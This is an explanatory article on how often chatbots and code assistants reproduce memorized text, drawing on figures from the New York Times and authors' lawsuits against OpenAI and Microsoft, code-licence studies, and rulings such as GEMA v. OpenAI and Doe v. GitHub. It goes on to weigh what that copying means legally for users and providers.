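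All 41 recitations appeared in at least ten files of public code, and 35 appeared in more than a hundred. The most common was the GNU General Public License, a standard software licence that appeared more than 700,000 times in the model's training data. Most of the copying happened near the start of a file, where the tool had little context. GitHub later changed Copilot so that it made no suggestions until a file had some minimum content, which would have prevented some of these cases. The employees mostly worked deep inside existing files, so people who write many short scripts from scratch might see more recitation.

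### From "a rare bug" to a court record

In January 2024, less than two weeks after The New York Times sued it, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that regurgitation, the output of memorized text, was "a rare bug". The Times's examples, which OpenAI dismissed as misuse, could not refute this claim because they showed only that GPT-4 could reproduce articles, not how often it did so for users.

Testing that claim requires OpenAI's logs. In a motion for sanctions against OpenAI, the Times and the other publishers say that OpenAI searched some of its logs for the Times's examples soon after the complaint (News Plaintiffs, 2026). The results are redacted in the public version of the motion.

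On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide central questions in the cases without a trial. The trade publication PPC Land lists five groups of news plaintiffs: the Times, eight newspapers known as the Daily News Plaintiffs, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR) and The Intercept. Together they claim rights in more than 10.8 million works. A separate group of well-known authors is suing over 212 books.

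OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news cases gives its own expert's count and the counts by the publishers' experts. OpenAI's memorandum of the same title (2026) in the authors' case gives the figures for the books. The last row of the table comes from Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026).

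| Works searched for | Whose expert | Conversations | Matches | Rate | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles of all five groups | OpenAI's | 20 million, ChatGPT | 24 | 0.00012% | 1.2 |
| The Times and Daily News articles | The publishers' | Not given | Not given | 0.00011% | 1.1 |
| Ziff Davis articles | The publisher's | Not given | Not given | 0.00002% | 0.2 |
| CIR articles | The publisher's | Not given | Not given | 0.000008% | 0.08 |
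| The Intercept's articles | The publisher's | Not given | Not given | 0.000002% | 0.02 |
| 212 books | OpenAI's | 20 million, ChatGPT | 14 | 0.00007% | 0.7 |
| 212 books | The authors' | 108 million, ChatGPT | 31 | 0.00003% | 0.3 |
| 212 books | The authors' | 8.2 million, Copilot | 24 | 0.00029% | 2.9 |

All these figures, including those from the plaintiffs' experts, come from the defendants' memoranda. Little of the authors' own account is public. The Authors Guild's brief (2026) has a section on how the models reproduce the authors' text to users, but nearly all of the evidence in it is blacked out.

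### What the ChatGPT counts measure

Each publisher's expert probably searched only for that publisher's own articles. If so, the publishers' rates measure different things and should be added together, though OpenAI presents them as several analyses that all found similarly tiny numbers. The sum is about 1.4 cases per million conversations, close to the 1.2 that OpenAI's expert found for all the publishers combined, so the two sides hardly disagree on the raw count.

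The publishers' experts did not all use the same set of conversations. The Intercept's rate is lower than 0.000005 percent, the rate for a single match in 20 million conversations. So its expert must have searched a larger collection, perhaps the 108 million conversations that OpenAI mentions elsewhere.

The matches were mostly short. For the news articles, OpenAI gives the longest verbatim matches as 29 and 43 words, without saying which search each figure belongs to. For the books, 12 of the 14 matches had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. No match made up more than 0.017 percent of a book. The book count includes near-verbatim matches, but the article count does not. OpenAI does not give a minimum match length for either rate, so it is unclear how many shorter matches its expert left out.

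The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per conversation or per answer. The 20 million conversations contained 95 million answers, almost five per conversation, so the rate for the books would be about 0.15 per million answers instead of 0.7 per million conversations.

OpenAI's expert also tested prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles. None of the more than 68,000 answers reproduced any of them. This shows that naming an article does not usually make the model reproduce its text, but it cannot confirm the rate in the logs. At 1.2 cases per million, 68,000 ordinary conversations would contain 0.08 cases on average, so we should expect to find none even if the true rate were several times higher.

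The experts on both sides also tried to force the models to copy. OpenAI's expert used adversarial prompts on 19 articles and recovered 2.3 percent of their content on average. The publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts, some of them to models that were never public, and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles. The Times alone asserts about six million works, so a small percentage can still be many articles. The authors' expert, Shawn Shan, fed the models long passages from the books in 5.3 million attempts. Fewer than 1 percent of these produced a match of 30 words, although one produced 1,899 consecutive words of *A Game of Thrones*. These results measure what the models can be made to copy, so they are not comparable with the rates in the table.

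A log entry alone does not show what the user wanted. The parties' first expert reports identified 68 alleged cases of copied news text in 108 million conversations. OpenAI's expert examined all 68 and concluded that in 63 of them the source would have been obvious to the user. Some of these users may have been looking for existing text, if they asked for the article by name or pasted in part of it. If he is right, only the other five cases resemble the Nginx tutorial, where a user could easily mistake copied text for new writing. His conclusion is one side's judgment, although OpenAI says the publishers did not rebut it.

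### Microsoft's Copilot

Shan searched 8.2 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot (not GitHub's programming tool of the same name) for text from the 212 books. He found 24 answers with at least 30 matching words, and nothing from 202 of the books. OpenAI's expert also found 24 matches, but this is a coincidence. Microsoft calls memorization "more a hypothetical technical curiosity than a practical reality".

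According to *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the parties' sample consisted of conversations that mentioned the publishers' websites. Microsoft argues that the low count is more convincing because this selection made matches more likely. That argument makes sense for news articles but much less for novels, because a conversation that mentions a newspaper's website is not especially likely to be about a John Grisham book. The rate for books could be higher or lower in Copilot conversations as a whole.

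According to Microsoft, an expert for the publishers found that 59,545 of the 8.2 million conversations shared at least 16 words with news content used for grounding. That is about one conversation in 138, and about 2,500 times the number of book matches. Grounding is another term for retrieval, so these matches are not evidence of memorization. Sixteen words is also a much lower threshold than 30, and Abu-Fadel does not say whether the words had to be consecutive. If they did not, many ordinary summaries would count as matches.

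An expert for the CIR found 51 cases of what Microsoft describes as "substantial overlap" with the CIR's reporting, or about 6 per million conversations. In the remarks Abu-Fadel reports, Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, rejected Microsoft's conclusion but did not dispute the numbers. He said the evidence showed the companies had used the newspaper's journalism to build products that could replace it.

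This comparison suggests that a chatbot with web access is much more likely to copy a sentence from a retrieved article than from the model's memory. The logs don't show how much more likely, because the two searches used different match lengths and different works.

### The dispute over the ChatGPT logs

The publishers do not accept the 20 million conversations as a fair sample. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They also asked the court to find that the complete logs contain, or would have contained, substantial reproduction of their articles, and to tell the jury so.

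They first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but accepted 20 million as a first step after OpenAI objected to the cost. OpenAI then resisted handing these over, and argued in a December 2025 memorandum that disclosing private conversations on this scale was out of proportion to the needs of the case (OpenAI, 2025). On 5 January 2026, Judge Stein upheld the order to produce them. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than in a wiretap case because they had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

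The publishers' first complaint is that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, including chats that users had deleted or held in a temporary mode, along with nearly all logs from the interface that software developers use. In May 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep everything it would otherwise delete. The publishers say the deletions continued, and that about 5 percent of the conversations selected for the sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it. OpenAI replaced these with other conversations, and did the same for 731,402 more that it said were affected by a processing error. The publishers say 10 percent of the sample was replaced, although their figures add up to closer to 9 percent.

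Substitutions on this scale can't explain most of the gap between one in a million and a few percent. If the two million missing conversations had contained copied articles ten times as often as the others, the overall rate would have been 2.3 per million instead of 1.2. To raise it to one in a thousand, about 20,000 of the missing conversations would have had to contain a copied article. This reasoning doesn't extend to the billions of deleted conversations, because nobody knows whether people who delete their chats or use a temporary mode ask for different things.

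Redactions could have affected the count more directly. To protect users, OpenAI first used software to make 19 billion redactions in the sample, about a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the end of fact-finding, but the publishers say that many names and web addresses were still missing. News articles are full of names, and a single redacted name breaks an exact match, so the publishers' rates may be too low. Nobody has reported how many redactions remained inside copied passages, so the size of the error is unknown.

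The publishers also complain that OpenAI concealed what it could search. OpenAI had told the court that it had no tool for finding the publishers' content in its logs. In April 2026, its witness Vincent Monaco testified about an internal effort called Project Giraffe. According to the publishers, by June 2023 OpenAI had used the project to build search tools and collect 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. A second set contained another 10 million. OpenAI had told the court that the Giraffe analysis was an attempt to answer "a different question", but conceded that this question was closely related to the publishers' own.

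The court ordered OpenAI to produce the set of 78 million conversations. OpenAI had opposed this, arguing that the conversations were incomplete, unrepresentative and drawn from the same pool as the 20 million. After the order, OpenAI said that the set had been available for inspection since April 2025. The court denied, for now, the publishers' request for analyses OpenAI had done after the litigation began.

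These 88 million conversations matter because OpenAI says it filters ChatGPT's answers, screening them against training passages that its tests had found easy to reproduce. Logs record what users received, so blocked text would not count as a match. The public version of the publishers' motion does not say when OpenAI began using the filter, and it redacts what OpenAI did with the filter after being sued. But OpenAI had collected the 78 million conversations before the authors or the Times sued, so they may show how ChatGPT behaved without the filter.

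If the filter were the main reason for the low rate, the older conversations should contain more matches per million. The figures for the books suggest the opposite. The authors' 108 million conversations appear to combine the newer 20 million and the older 88 million. If both sides had counted in the same way, 14 of the 31 matches would be in the newer sample and 17 in the older sets, or about 0.7 and 0.2 per million. The comparison is weak because different experts made the two counts, ChatGPT ran on different models in the two periods, and the older sets contain no conversations with retrieval, which may have produced some of the newer matches.

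The court had not yet ruled on the motion for sanctions when the parties filed their September briefs. PPC Land reports that the publishers are therefore pressing their claims about copied answers only against Microsoft for now.

### Why 7 to 15 percent and 0.00012 percent can both be right

Aerni and colleagues found that 7 to 15 percent of chatbots' text overlapped with the web. OpenAI's expert found copied articles in 0.00012 percent of conversations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of text and the second is a share of conversations.

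| | Aerni and colleagues | OpenAI's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Share of what | Characters | Conversations |
| Length of matches | 50 characters or more, about 8 or 9 words | Longest reported matches 29 and 43 words |
| Text searched for matches | Ten terabytes of the web | The publishers' articles |
| Requests | Mostly requests for a piece of writing | Whatever people asked ChatGPT |
| Filtering | None known for most of the models | OpenAI's output filter for at least part of the period |

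A rough calculation shows how much each difference contributes. The first step is to count answers instead of characters, and only those with longer matches. In the chatbot study, about 2.5 percent of answers (25,000 per million) contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 percent contained one of 1,000 characters. If the share falls steadily between those two points on logarithmic scales, about 0.6 percent of answers (6,000 per million) contain a match of thirty words, or about 180 characters. Barmina and colleagues found similar rates after everyday sentences.

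If the average article has 600 words, the publishers' 10.8 million works amount to about 39 gigabytes, or 0.4 percent of ten terabytes. If matches were spread evenly over the web, 0.4 percent of the 6,000, or about 23 per million, would come from these works.

| What is counted | Cases per million |
|---|---|
| Answers with a match of 100 characters anywhere on the web | 25,000 |
| Answers with a match of about 30 words (estimate) | 6,000 |
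| The same, but only from the publishers' works (estimate) | 23 |
| Conversations with copied articles, as counted by OpenAI's expert | 1.2 |

Match length and the choice of works therefore account for most of the difference. The last step, from 23 to 1.2, is a factor of about 20 and has several possible explanations. Models mostly repeat text that exists in many copies, such as licences and Wikipedia articles. Few of the Times's works are likely to have been copied so widely, because more than 95 percent date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds from before 1981. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and the filter blocks some of what remains. Many everyday answers are also much shorter than the essays and tutorials in the chatbot study. However, a conversation contains almost five answers on average, which should raise the rate per conversation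 and makes the unexplained factor larger. We can't separate these causes using the published figures.

Each step of the calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of several. It is meant only to show that the two results do not conflict. A chatbot can repeat short phrases from the web in nearly every long answer and still very rarely reproduce 30 words from a particular newspaper's archive.

### What one in a million amounts to

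At 1.2 cases per million conversations, somebody who has ten conversations with ChatGPT every day would receive a copied passage from these publishers about once in 230 years.

For the company, the same rate means 1,200 cases in every billion conversations. The rate is based on only 24 cases, so even if the sample were perfect, the true number could be anywhere from about 770 to 1,800. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a week, there would be over 60,000 cases a year. Adding the 14 matches with the authors' books raises the rate to 1,900 per billion.

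These totals cover only the works in the lawsuits and can't easily be extended to other works. An average per work would be misleading, because the 212 books account for 14 cases while more than ten million articles account for 24. Even allowing for the greater length of books, ChatGPT repeated text from them at a far higher rate, probably because fans and reviewers quote famous novels widely online.

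The lawsuits also leave out the material that models copy most readily, such as software licences, configuration files and Wikipedia articles, so the experts had no reason to look for it. If the estimate of 0.6 percent held for ordinary conversations, a billion conversations would contain about six million matches of 30 words or more with some page on the web. The true number may be much lower, because the estimate comes from 2024 models answering requests for long pieces of writing. OpenAI could measure it by searching its logs for matches with all of its training data, instead of only the plaintiffs' works, but it has not published such a count.

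## What does it mean for the person who publishes the text or ships the code?

Someone who asks a chatbot for an article and posts the answer online may publish another person's text without knowing it. Copied passages come without quotation marks, and the user may never have seen the source. According to OpenAI's expert, users would have recognized the source in most of the cases of copied news text found in the company's logs. But they are unlikely to recognize a paragraph from an obscure website or a function from a stranger's program. The user is also easier to catch than the provider, because a copyright owner can find a published copy with an ordinary web search but needs a lawsuit to search a company's chat logs.

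### What the copyright owner has to prove

In US law, infringement means copying protected expression from someone's work without permission or a legal excuse such as fair use. To prove copying, the owner usually has to show access and substantial similarity, as Cohen (2025) explains in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*. Access means the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the work, which is easy to show for a page on the open web. Substantial similarity has no fixed measure. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, asks whether an ordinary audience would find the works similar in their "total concept and feel". Copyright covers an author's expression but not the facts or ideas behind it, so it can protect a cookbook's text but not the method for cooking a dish.

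Copying can infringe copyright even if it isn't deliberate. In 1976 a federal court held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", although it accepted that he had copied the tune subconsciously. Some legal scholars argue that liability should require some act of will or causation by the defendant. Cohen sympathizes with them, because users have no practical way to tell whether an answer infringes, but doesn't claim that courts will agree.

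Someone who infringes unknowingly can owe less in damages. Under section 504 of the US Copyright Act, an owner who registered the work in time can claim between $750 and $30,000 per work without proving any loss. A court can lower this to $200 if the infringer neither knew nor had reason to suspect that they were infringing. Under section 401, a defendant who had access to published copies with a copyright notice generally cannot claim innocence. It is unclear how this applies to someone who saw the text only in a chatbot's answer, without the notice.

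Writing the same words independently is not infringement, but a chatbot user will find it hard to argue that she did so. She can honestly say that she never saw the source, but the words came from a model that had trained on it, and indirect copying still counts as copying. She cannot inspect the training data to show that the source wasn't in it, and a long exact match is strong evidence against her because models almost never produce one by ordinary prediction. A court might decide that a model's training does not give its users access to the work. But if the work was on a public page, the owner could still argue that the user had access to it.

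### A phrase, a sentence and a long passage

A user who publishes the stock phrase from Claude 3 Haiku, "The sun was setting, casting long shadows across", takes almost no legal risk, because US copyright does not protect short phrases of this kind. An overlap rate made up of such matches is a poor measure of a user's liability.

A distinctive sentence is harder to judge. If an answer contains an unusual 150-character comparison from a published essay, the wording makes copying easy to show, but one sentence may be too small a part of a long essay to matter. It could matter more if it came from a short poem, where it would be a large part of the work. US law sets no safe number of words. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir of some 200,000 words, partly because they came from the heart of the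 book. *LLMs and Memorization* uses a 160-character threshold, taken from a German law on online platforms, to flag possible infringements. The threshold is convenient for counting, but a US court would not treat a 150-character sentence as safe because it falls below that limit.

With passages of 1,000 characters, copying is rarely in doubt, but the legal consequences depend on the text. Claude 3 Opus copied 1,170 characters on black holes from Wikipedia. Anyone may use the facts in that passage, but copyright probably protects the wording, which runs to nearly 200 words. Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to reuse the text if they credit it and share adapted versions under the same terms. A user who posts the passage without credit loses that permission, but regains it by correcting the mistake within 30 days of discovering it. Passages from newspapers and textbooks usually have no such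 licence.

Claude 3 Haiku's Nginx configuration file is nearly as long, but it probably has much less copyright protection, because the server and common practice determine most of it. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a leading US software case, the court removed elements dictated by efficiency or external constraints before comparing the two programs (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026, *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*). After such filtering, little of the configuration file might remain except the programmer's comment and perhaps the arrangement.

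### Cohen's definition of a blameless user

Cohen, a computer scientist, asks what a provider could guarantee to a careful user. An earlier proposal, near access-freeness, compares the real model with one trained without a particular work. For any single prompt, the real model must be at most 2ᵏ times as likely to produce something similar to that work, where k is a chosen limit. Cohen proves that this requirement is not enough, because a user can still reconstruct training text by sending many prompts that each reveal a little. A model built with the proposal's main algorithm can also return a work word for word when the prompt describes only the work's ideas, as many ordinary requests do.

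Cohen's alternative takes its name from clean-room design, a way of making compatible products without copying. One team studies the original and writes a specification, and another team that has never seen the original builds the product from it. The definition imagines a similar separation:

1. Take a copyrighted work c and remove it from the training data, along with everything derived from it.
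2. Train a second model on the remaining data, using the same method.
3. Let the same user, with the same knowledge, work with this second model.

The user is "β-blameless" if, for every work c, including works that were never in the training data, the probability of producing something substantially similar to c in this setting is at most β. A training method is "(κ, β)-clean" if every β-blameless user of the real model has a probability of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work.

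Someone who requests an article on black holes passes this test for the Wikipedia passage, because a model trained without the Wikipedia article or its copies would almost never write those 1,170 characters. Someone who pastes in a newspaper article and asks the model to repeat it fails, because a model trained without that article could repeat it too. But if the definition is read literally, a user who asks for the text of *Harry Potter* by name also passes, because a model trained without the book could not supply it. The test therefore detects whether the user supplied the protected expression, but not whether the user wanted a copy.

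The main positive result concerns differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one item in the training data can affect the model. A parameter ε sets the limit, and a second parameter δ allows for a small chance of exceeding it. Cohen proves that such training is clean if the dataset is "golden", meaning that no more than one item in it contains or derives from any given copyrighted work. If N is the number of copyrighted works represented in the data, the guarantee holds for

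κ ≥ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, the guaranteed limit on the user's risk of copying is about 30 million times β, the user's risk in the clean room. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. The limit is about 3 percent if β is one in a billion, but above 100 percent if β is one in a million, so in that case it guarantees nothing.

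Cohen illustrates the result with a wedding speaker who accepts a 10 percent risk and a bestselling novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk. According to the paper, the speaker needs a β of about 10⁻⁶ and the novelist about 10⁻¹⁵. But the formula requires about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, so even the speaker needs a value near the limit of what Cohen considers achievable.

The theorem can't protect users of today's chatbots. Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough for pretraining, though one with tens of thousands of items might be feasible for later training. Models are most likely to repeat text that has many copies in the training data, and a golden dataset excludes such duplication. If a work appears in ten items, the factor e^ε for that work becomes e^(10ε), or about 5 × 10²¹ for ε = 5. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen strongly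 believes that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, but admits to having no good argument for this.

### Licence duties in copied code

Programmers often publish code under open-source licences, which let others reuse it on certain conditions. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 mainly require users to keep the copyright notice and licence text, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to state what they changed. Copyleft licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) also require anyone who distributes a program derived from the code to offer its source under the same terms.

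A company that unknowingly ships a protected GPL function in a closed program may have to replace the function, negotiate with its author or release its own source code. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) gives the example of the video game Quake, whose source code is under the GPL. A programmer who receives part of it from a model without attribution may break the licence without knowing that one applies. Searching for the code online does not always reveal the correct licence, because people often repost code under the wrong one.

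Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, tested how often models copy licensed functions and whether they can name the licence. They first set a standard for similarity meant to rule out independent creation. The original function had to be longer than ten lines and have a cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through the code) above 3. The generated version had to score above 0.6 out of 1 on at least one of three measures of text similarity and share at least one identical comment with the original.

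They developed this standard using WizardCoder, an open model with public training data, and 20,000 functions, half of them from that data. The standard flagged 24 outputs, all for functions from the training data. In a second trial with two models, it flagged 33, again all for functions from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then judged these 33 pairs without knowing their origin. On average, they ruled out independent creation for 32.

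The benchmark itself consists of 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files. Xu and colleagues gave 14 models the code and description that precede each function and asked them to complete it. When the result was strikingly similar to the original, they asked for the licence. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Strikingly similar | Correct for permissive licences | Correct for copyleft licences |
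|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | No cases |

Even correct answers may not show that a model can identify where its code comes from. Apache 2.0 covers 84 percent of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would do about as well as GPT-4o on permissive licences, and it would get every copyleft case wrong. Across all 14 models there were only 25 copyleft cases, and the only correct answers were two from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A chatbot is therefore not a reliable way for a user to identify the licence.

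The copying rates don't apply directly to everyday programming. The prompts contained the original file's code and description, so they were closer to a prefix test than to a request in the user's own words. The functions were also unusually widespread. On the other hand, the strict standard misses copies without an identical comment. GitHub's 2021 study of its employees was closer to ordinary use and found copying far less often.

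Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses*, studied how the surrounding code affects copying. They took roughly 6,900 Java methods (functions inside a larger unit called a class) from popular copyleft projects and asked GPT-4 Turbo to write each one five times. They compared the answers with the originals using JPlag, a plagiarism detector for code, and treated a similarity of at least 0.7 as suspicious.

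| What the model received | Average of five answers suspicious | Most similar of five suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| The method's name, inputs and description | 1.48% | 3.35% |
| The same, plus the rest of the class | 9.73% | 19.50% |

Colombo and colleagues warn that a programmer who accepts one copied method makes further copying more likely. The experiment is consistent with this, but it gave the model the entire original class except for one method, and a user would start with much less. It also had no comparison with code the model had never seen. A model could infer much of the missing method from the names and style of the others. One of the published examples solves a well-known programming puzzle that requires the message "Too chaotic", so finding that message in both versions is weak evidence of copying.

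A low similarity score doesn't prove independence either. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings, released a version rewritten with an AI agent and changed its licence from copyleft to MIT. When the original author objected, the maintainer reported a JPlag similarity of at most 1.29 percent to the previous version.

Moumoula and colleagues tested this kind of evidence by having AI agents rewrite six copyleft projects from scratch with access to the original code. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 were less than 25 percent similar to the original. Scores could be very different even when the same agent had the same instructions. In 7 of 18 combinations of project and agent, the three runs fell on both sides of the 25 percent mark.

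These agents worked from files rather than memory, but a user who relies on a similarity score faces a similar problem. A low score shows that the wording or structure changed, but it doesn't show that the code was written independently. A model trained on a project is also poorly suited to clean-room work, because it may have memorized the code that a clean-room team is not supposed to see.

### The missing copyright notice

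When a model repeats code without the author's name or licence, a court may have to decide whether someone illegally removed them. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI under section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing or altering copyright management information, including authors' names, copyright notices and licence terms. The complaint contained examples of GitHub Copilot repeating the programmers' own code almost word for word.

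On 16 September 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of this claim. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to sue, but held that Copilot does not remove information from an existing copy and, in the court's view, creates new works that never contained it. The court did not consider a separate theory about the system's input side, because the programmers had forfeited it.

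The ruling is about the makers of the tool, but the same reasoning should help a user who publishes code that the model produced without a licence notice. A user who deletes a notice that the model did reproduce is in a weaker position, because that user has removed something. The ruling also does not make the code free to use, and the appeal did not concern the complaint's two breach-of-contract claims. In CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), published by a technology trade group that had filed a brief on the companies' side, John Lee writes that generated code can still lead to copyright or DMCA liability, and that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

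### Promises to pay

Several AI companies offer an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's legal costs and damages if someone sues over the output. OpenAI's indemnity, as announced in November 2023, covered ChatGPT Enterprise and the developer platform but not the free chatbot. Microsoft had made a similar offer to commercial customers two months earlier, provided they used its built-in safeguards and content filters. A programmer's protection may therefore depend on the subscription and on settings such as a code-matching filter.

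The exclusions can matter as much as the promise of protection. Cohen quotes OpenAI's terms as of June 2025, which excluded output that the customer had modified or used with other companies' products or services. They also excluded cases where the customer had no right to use the input. Most people edit a draft before publishing it, and programmers normally insert a generated function into a larger program, so the first exclusion, read literally, could remove protection from much ordinary use. Deciding whether it applies could require experts to reconstruct how the customer made the final product.

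Cohen proposes a simpler rule: the provider pays if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could check this without judging the user's conduct. The rule would cover many cases in which repetition made the model likely to copy, but it would require providers to open their training data to inspection. Even a generous indemnity gives the customer only money, not a licence, and a court can still order a publisher to withdraw a book or a company to stop selling a program.

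### Plagiarism without infringement

Plagiarism means presenting someone else's words or ideas as one's own. Universities, publishers and employers set the rules, and they differ on whether it has to be intentional. The duty to give credit doesn't expire with copyright, so a student who submits a paragraph from a 19th-century book can commit plagiarism without infringing copyright. So can someone who puts another person's unusual idea in new words, or copies a distinctive sentence too short to support a lawsuit. A website that reprints a whole newspaper article without permission but under the reporter's name infringes copyright without plagiarizing.

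*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* describes using generated code without crediting its original authors as unfair to them and, depending on the context, possibly plagiarism. Programmers routinely reuse standard solutions, so a missing credit that nobody would notice in a company's software could be a serious offence in a programming exam.

Disclosing chatbot use only partly solves the problem. A writer who states that a chatbot drafted an article no longer claims to have written every sentence, but whoever wrote a copied passage still gets no credit. Readers may also take the statement to mean that the text is new.

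## Is the provider liable, and is the model itself a copy?

A company that builds a chatbot can copy a work in three ways. It copies the work into its training data, the model's weights may then hold some of the text, and the chatbot may repeat that text in an answer. Copyright owners control the reproduction of their works, so the company needs permission or a legal excuse for each copy. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, developers of generative AI face more than a hundred pending infringement lawsuits. Most challenge the training, but a growing number concern the outputs.

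Whether ordinary prompts bring out the text matters for all three acts, but for different reasons:

| Act | When the copying happens | Why ordinary prompts matter |
|---|---|---|
| Copying works to train | Before anyone uses the model | It is harder to excuse the copying if the product gives readers the same text |
| Holding works in the weights | During training, and again whenever someone copies the model | The answers are evidence that the weights contain the text, and easy extraction may be part of the legal test |
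| Giving works out in answers | Each time an answer repeats the text | The simpler the prompt, the harder it is to blame the user |

### The Munich judgment on song lyrics

A German court has ruled against a provider over both its model's weights and the model's answers. GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine German song lyrics, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I largely ruled in GEMA's favour, as Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*.

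GEMA showed that very simple prompts could make ChatGPT output complete lyrics, according to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025). The prompts asked for the words of a named song. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly gave matching answers with online search off. It therefore could not have fetched the words from a web page.

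OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts and that their parameters only reflect what they learned from the whole dataset. It also argued that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts. The court rejected both arguments.

In considering whether the weights contained a copy, the court distinguished between extracting information from a text and copying the text itself. According to PwC's *LG München*, it compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and ruled out a chance match because the lyrics were too long and complex. It concluded that the models' parameters contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and did not think it mattered that the parameters hold only probabilities.

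The court found two acts of reproduction, one in the model and another in the answer, as Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. OpenAI had relied on an exception in German and European law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find information such as patterns and trends. The court accepted that this exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling a training dataset, but held that it does not cover training that leaves the lyrics in the model. A developer's legal position in Germany could therefore depend on how much its model memorizes, which the developer may not know.

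According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court held OpenAI responsible for the answers because the company had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models and designed their architecture. In the court's view, the models largely determined what the answers contained. Users were not responsible for the answers if they had simply asked for a song's words.

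GEMA's prompts asked for existing texts, so the court did not decide whether a provider is liable when a user asks for new writing and receives a copied passage. Its reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to that case, because a user who asks for a server tutorial, unlike one who asks for the words of "Männer", has not chosen any particular text. The reasoning would be harder to apply to a user who pastes in half of an article and asks for the rest.

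GEMA won an injunction, disclosure of information and damages, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. The order would be difficult to follow for the two models in the case, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because nobody has a reliable way to delete nine songs from a model's weights. An appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The regional court saw no need to ask the European Court of Justice for guidance, so for now its reading of European law is that of a single court of first instance.

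England's High Court had reached the opposite result a week earlier, on different evidence. It held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs.

### Fair use and what reaches the reader

The United States has no specific exception for text and data mining, so AI companies rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors:

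- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative (adds something new, with a different purpose)
- the nature of the original work
- how much of the work the defendant used
- the effect on the market for the work

In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York applied these factors to Google Books. Google had scanned entire books but showed searchers only snippets an eighth of a page long. As Cooper and Grimmelmann describe, it also blocked one snippet on every page and one complete page in ten. The court ruled that this was fair use. AI companies can therefore argue that they may copy whole works internally, as long as they control how much of the text reaches the public.

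This argument succeeded in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Judge William Alsup decided in San Francisco in June 2025. The authors suing Anthropic claimed that its models had memorized their books, and Alsup assumed this was true. But they did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy. Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent such output, and Alsup compared this filter to Google's limits on snippets. He held that the training was fair use, but said the case would have been different if infringing text had reached users.

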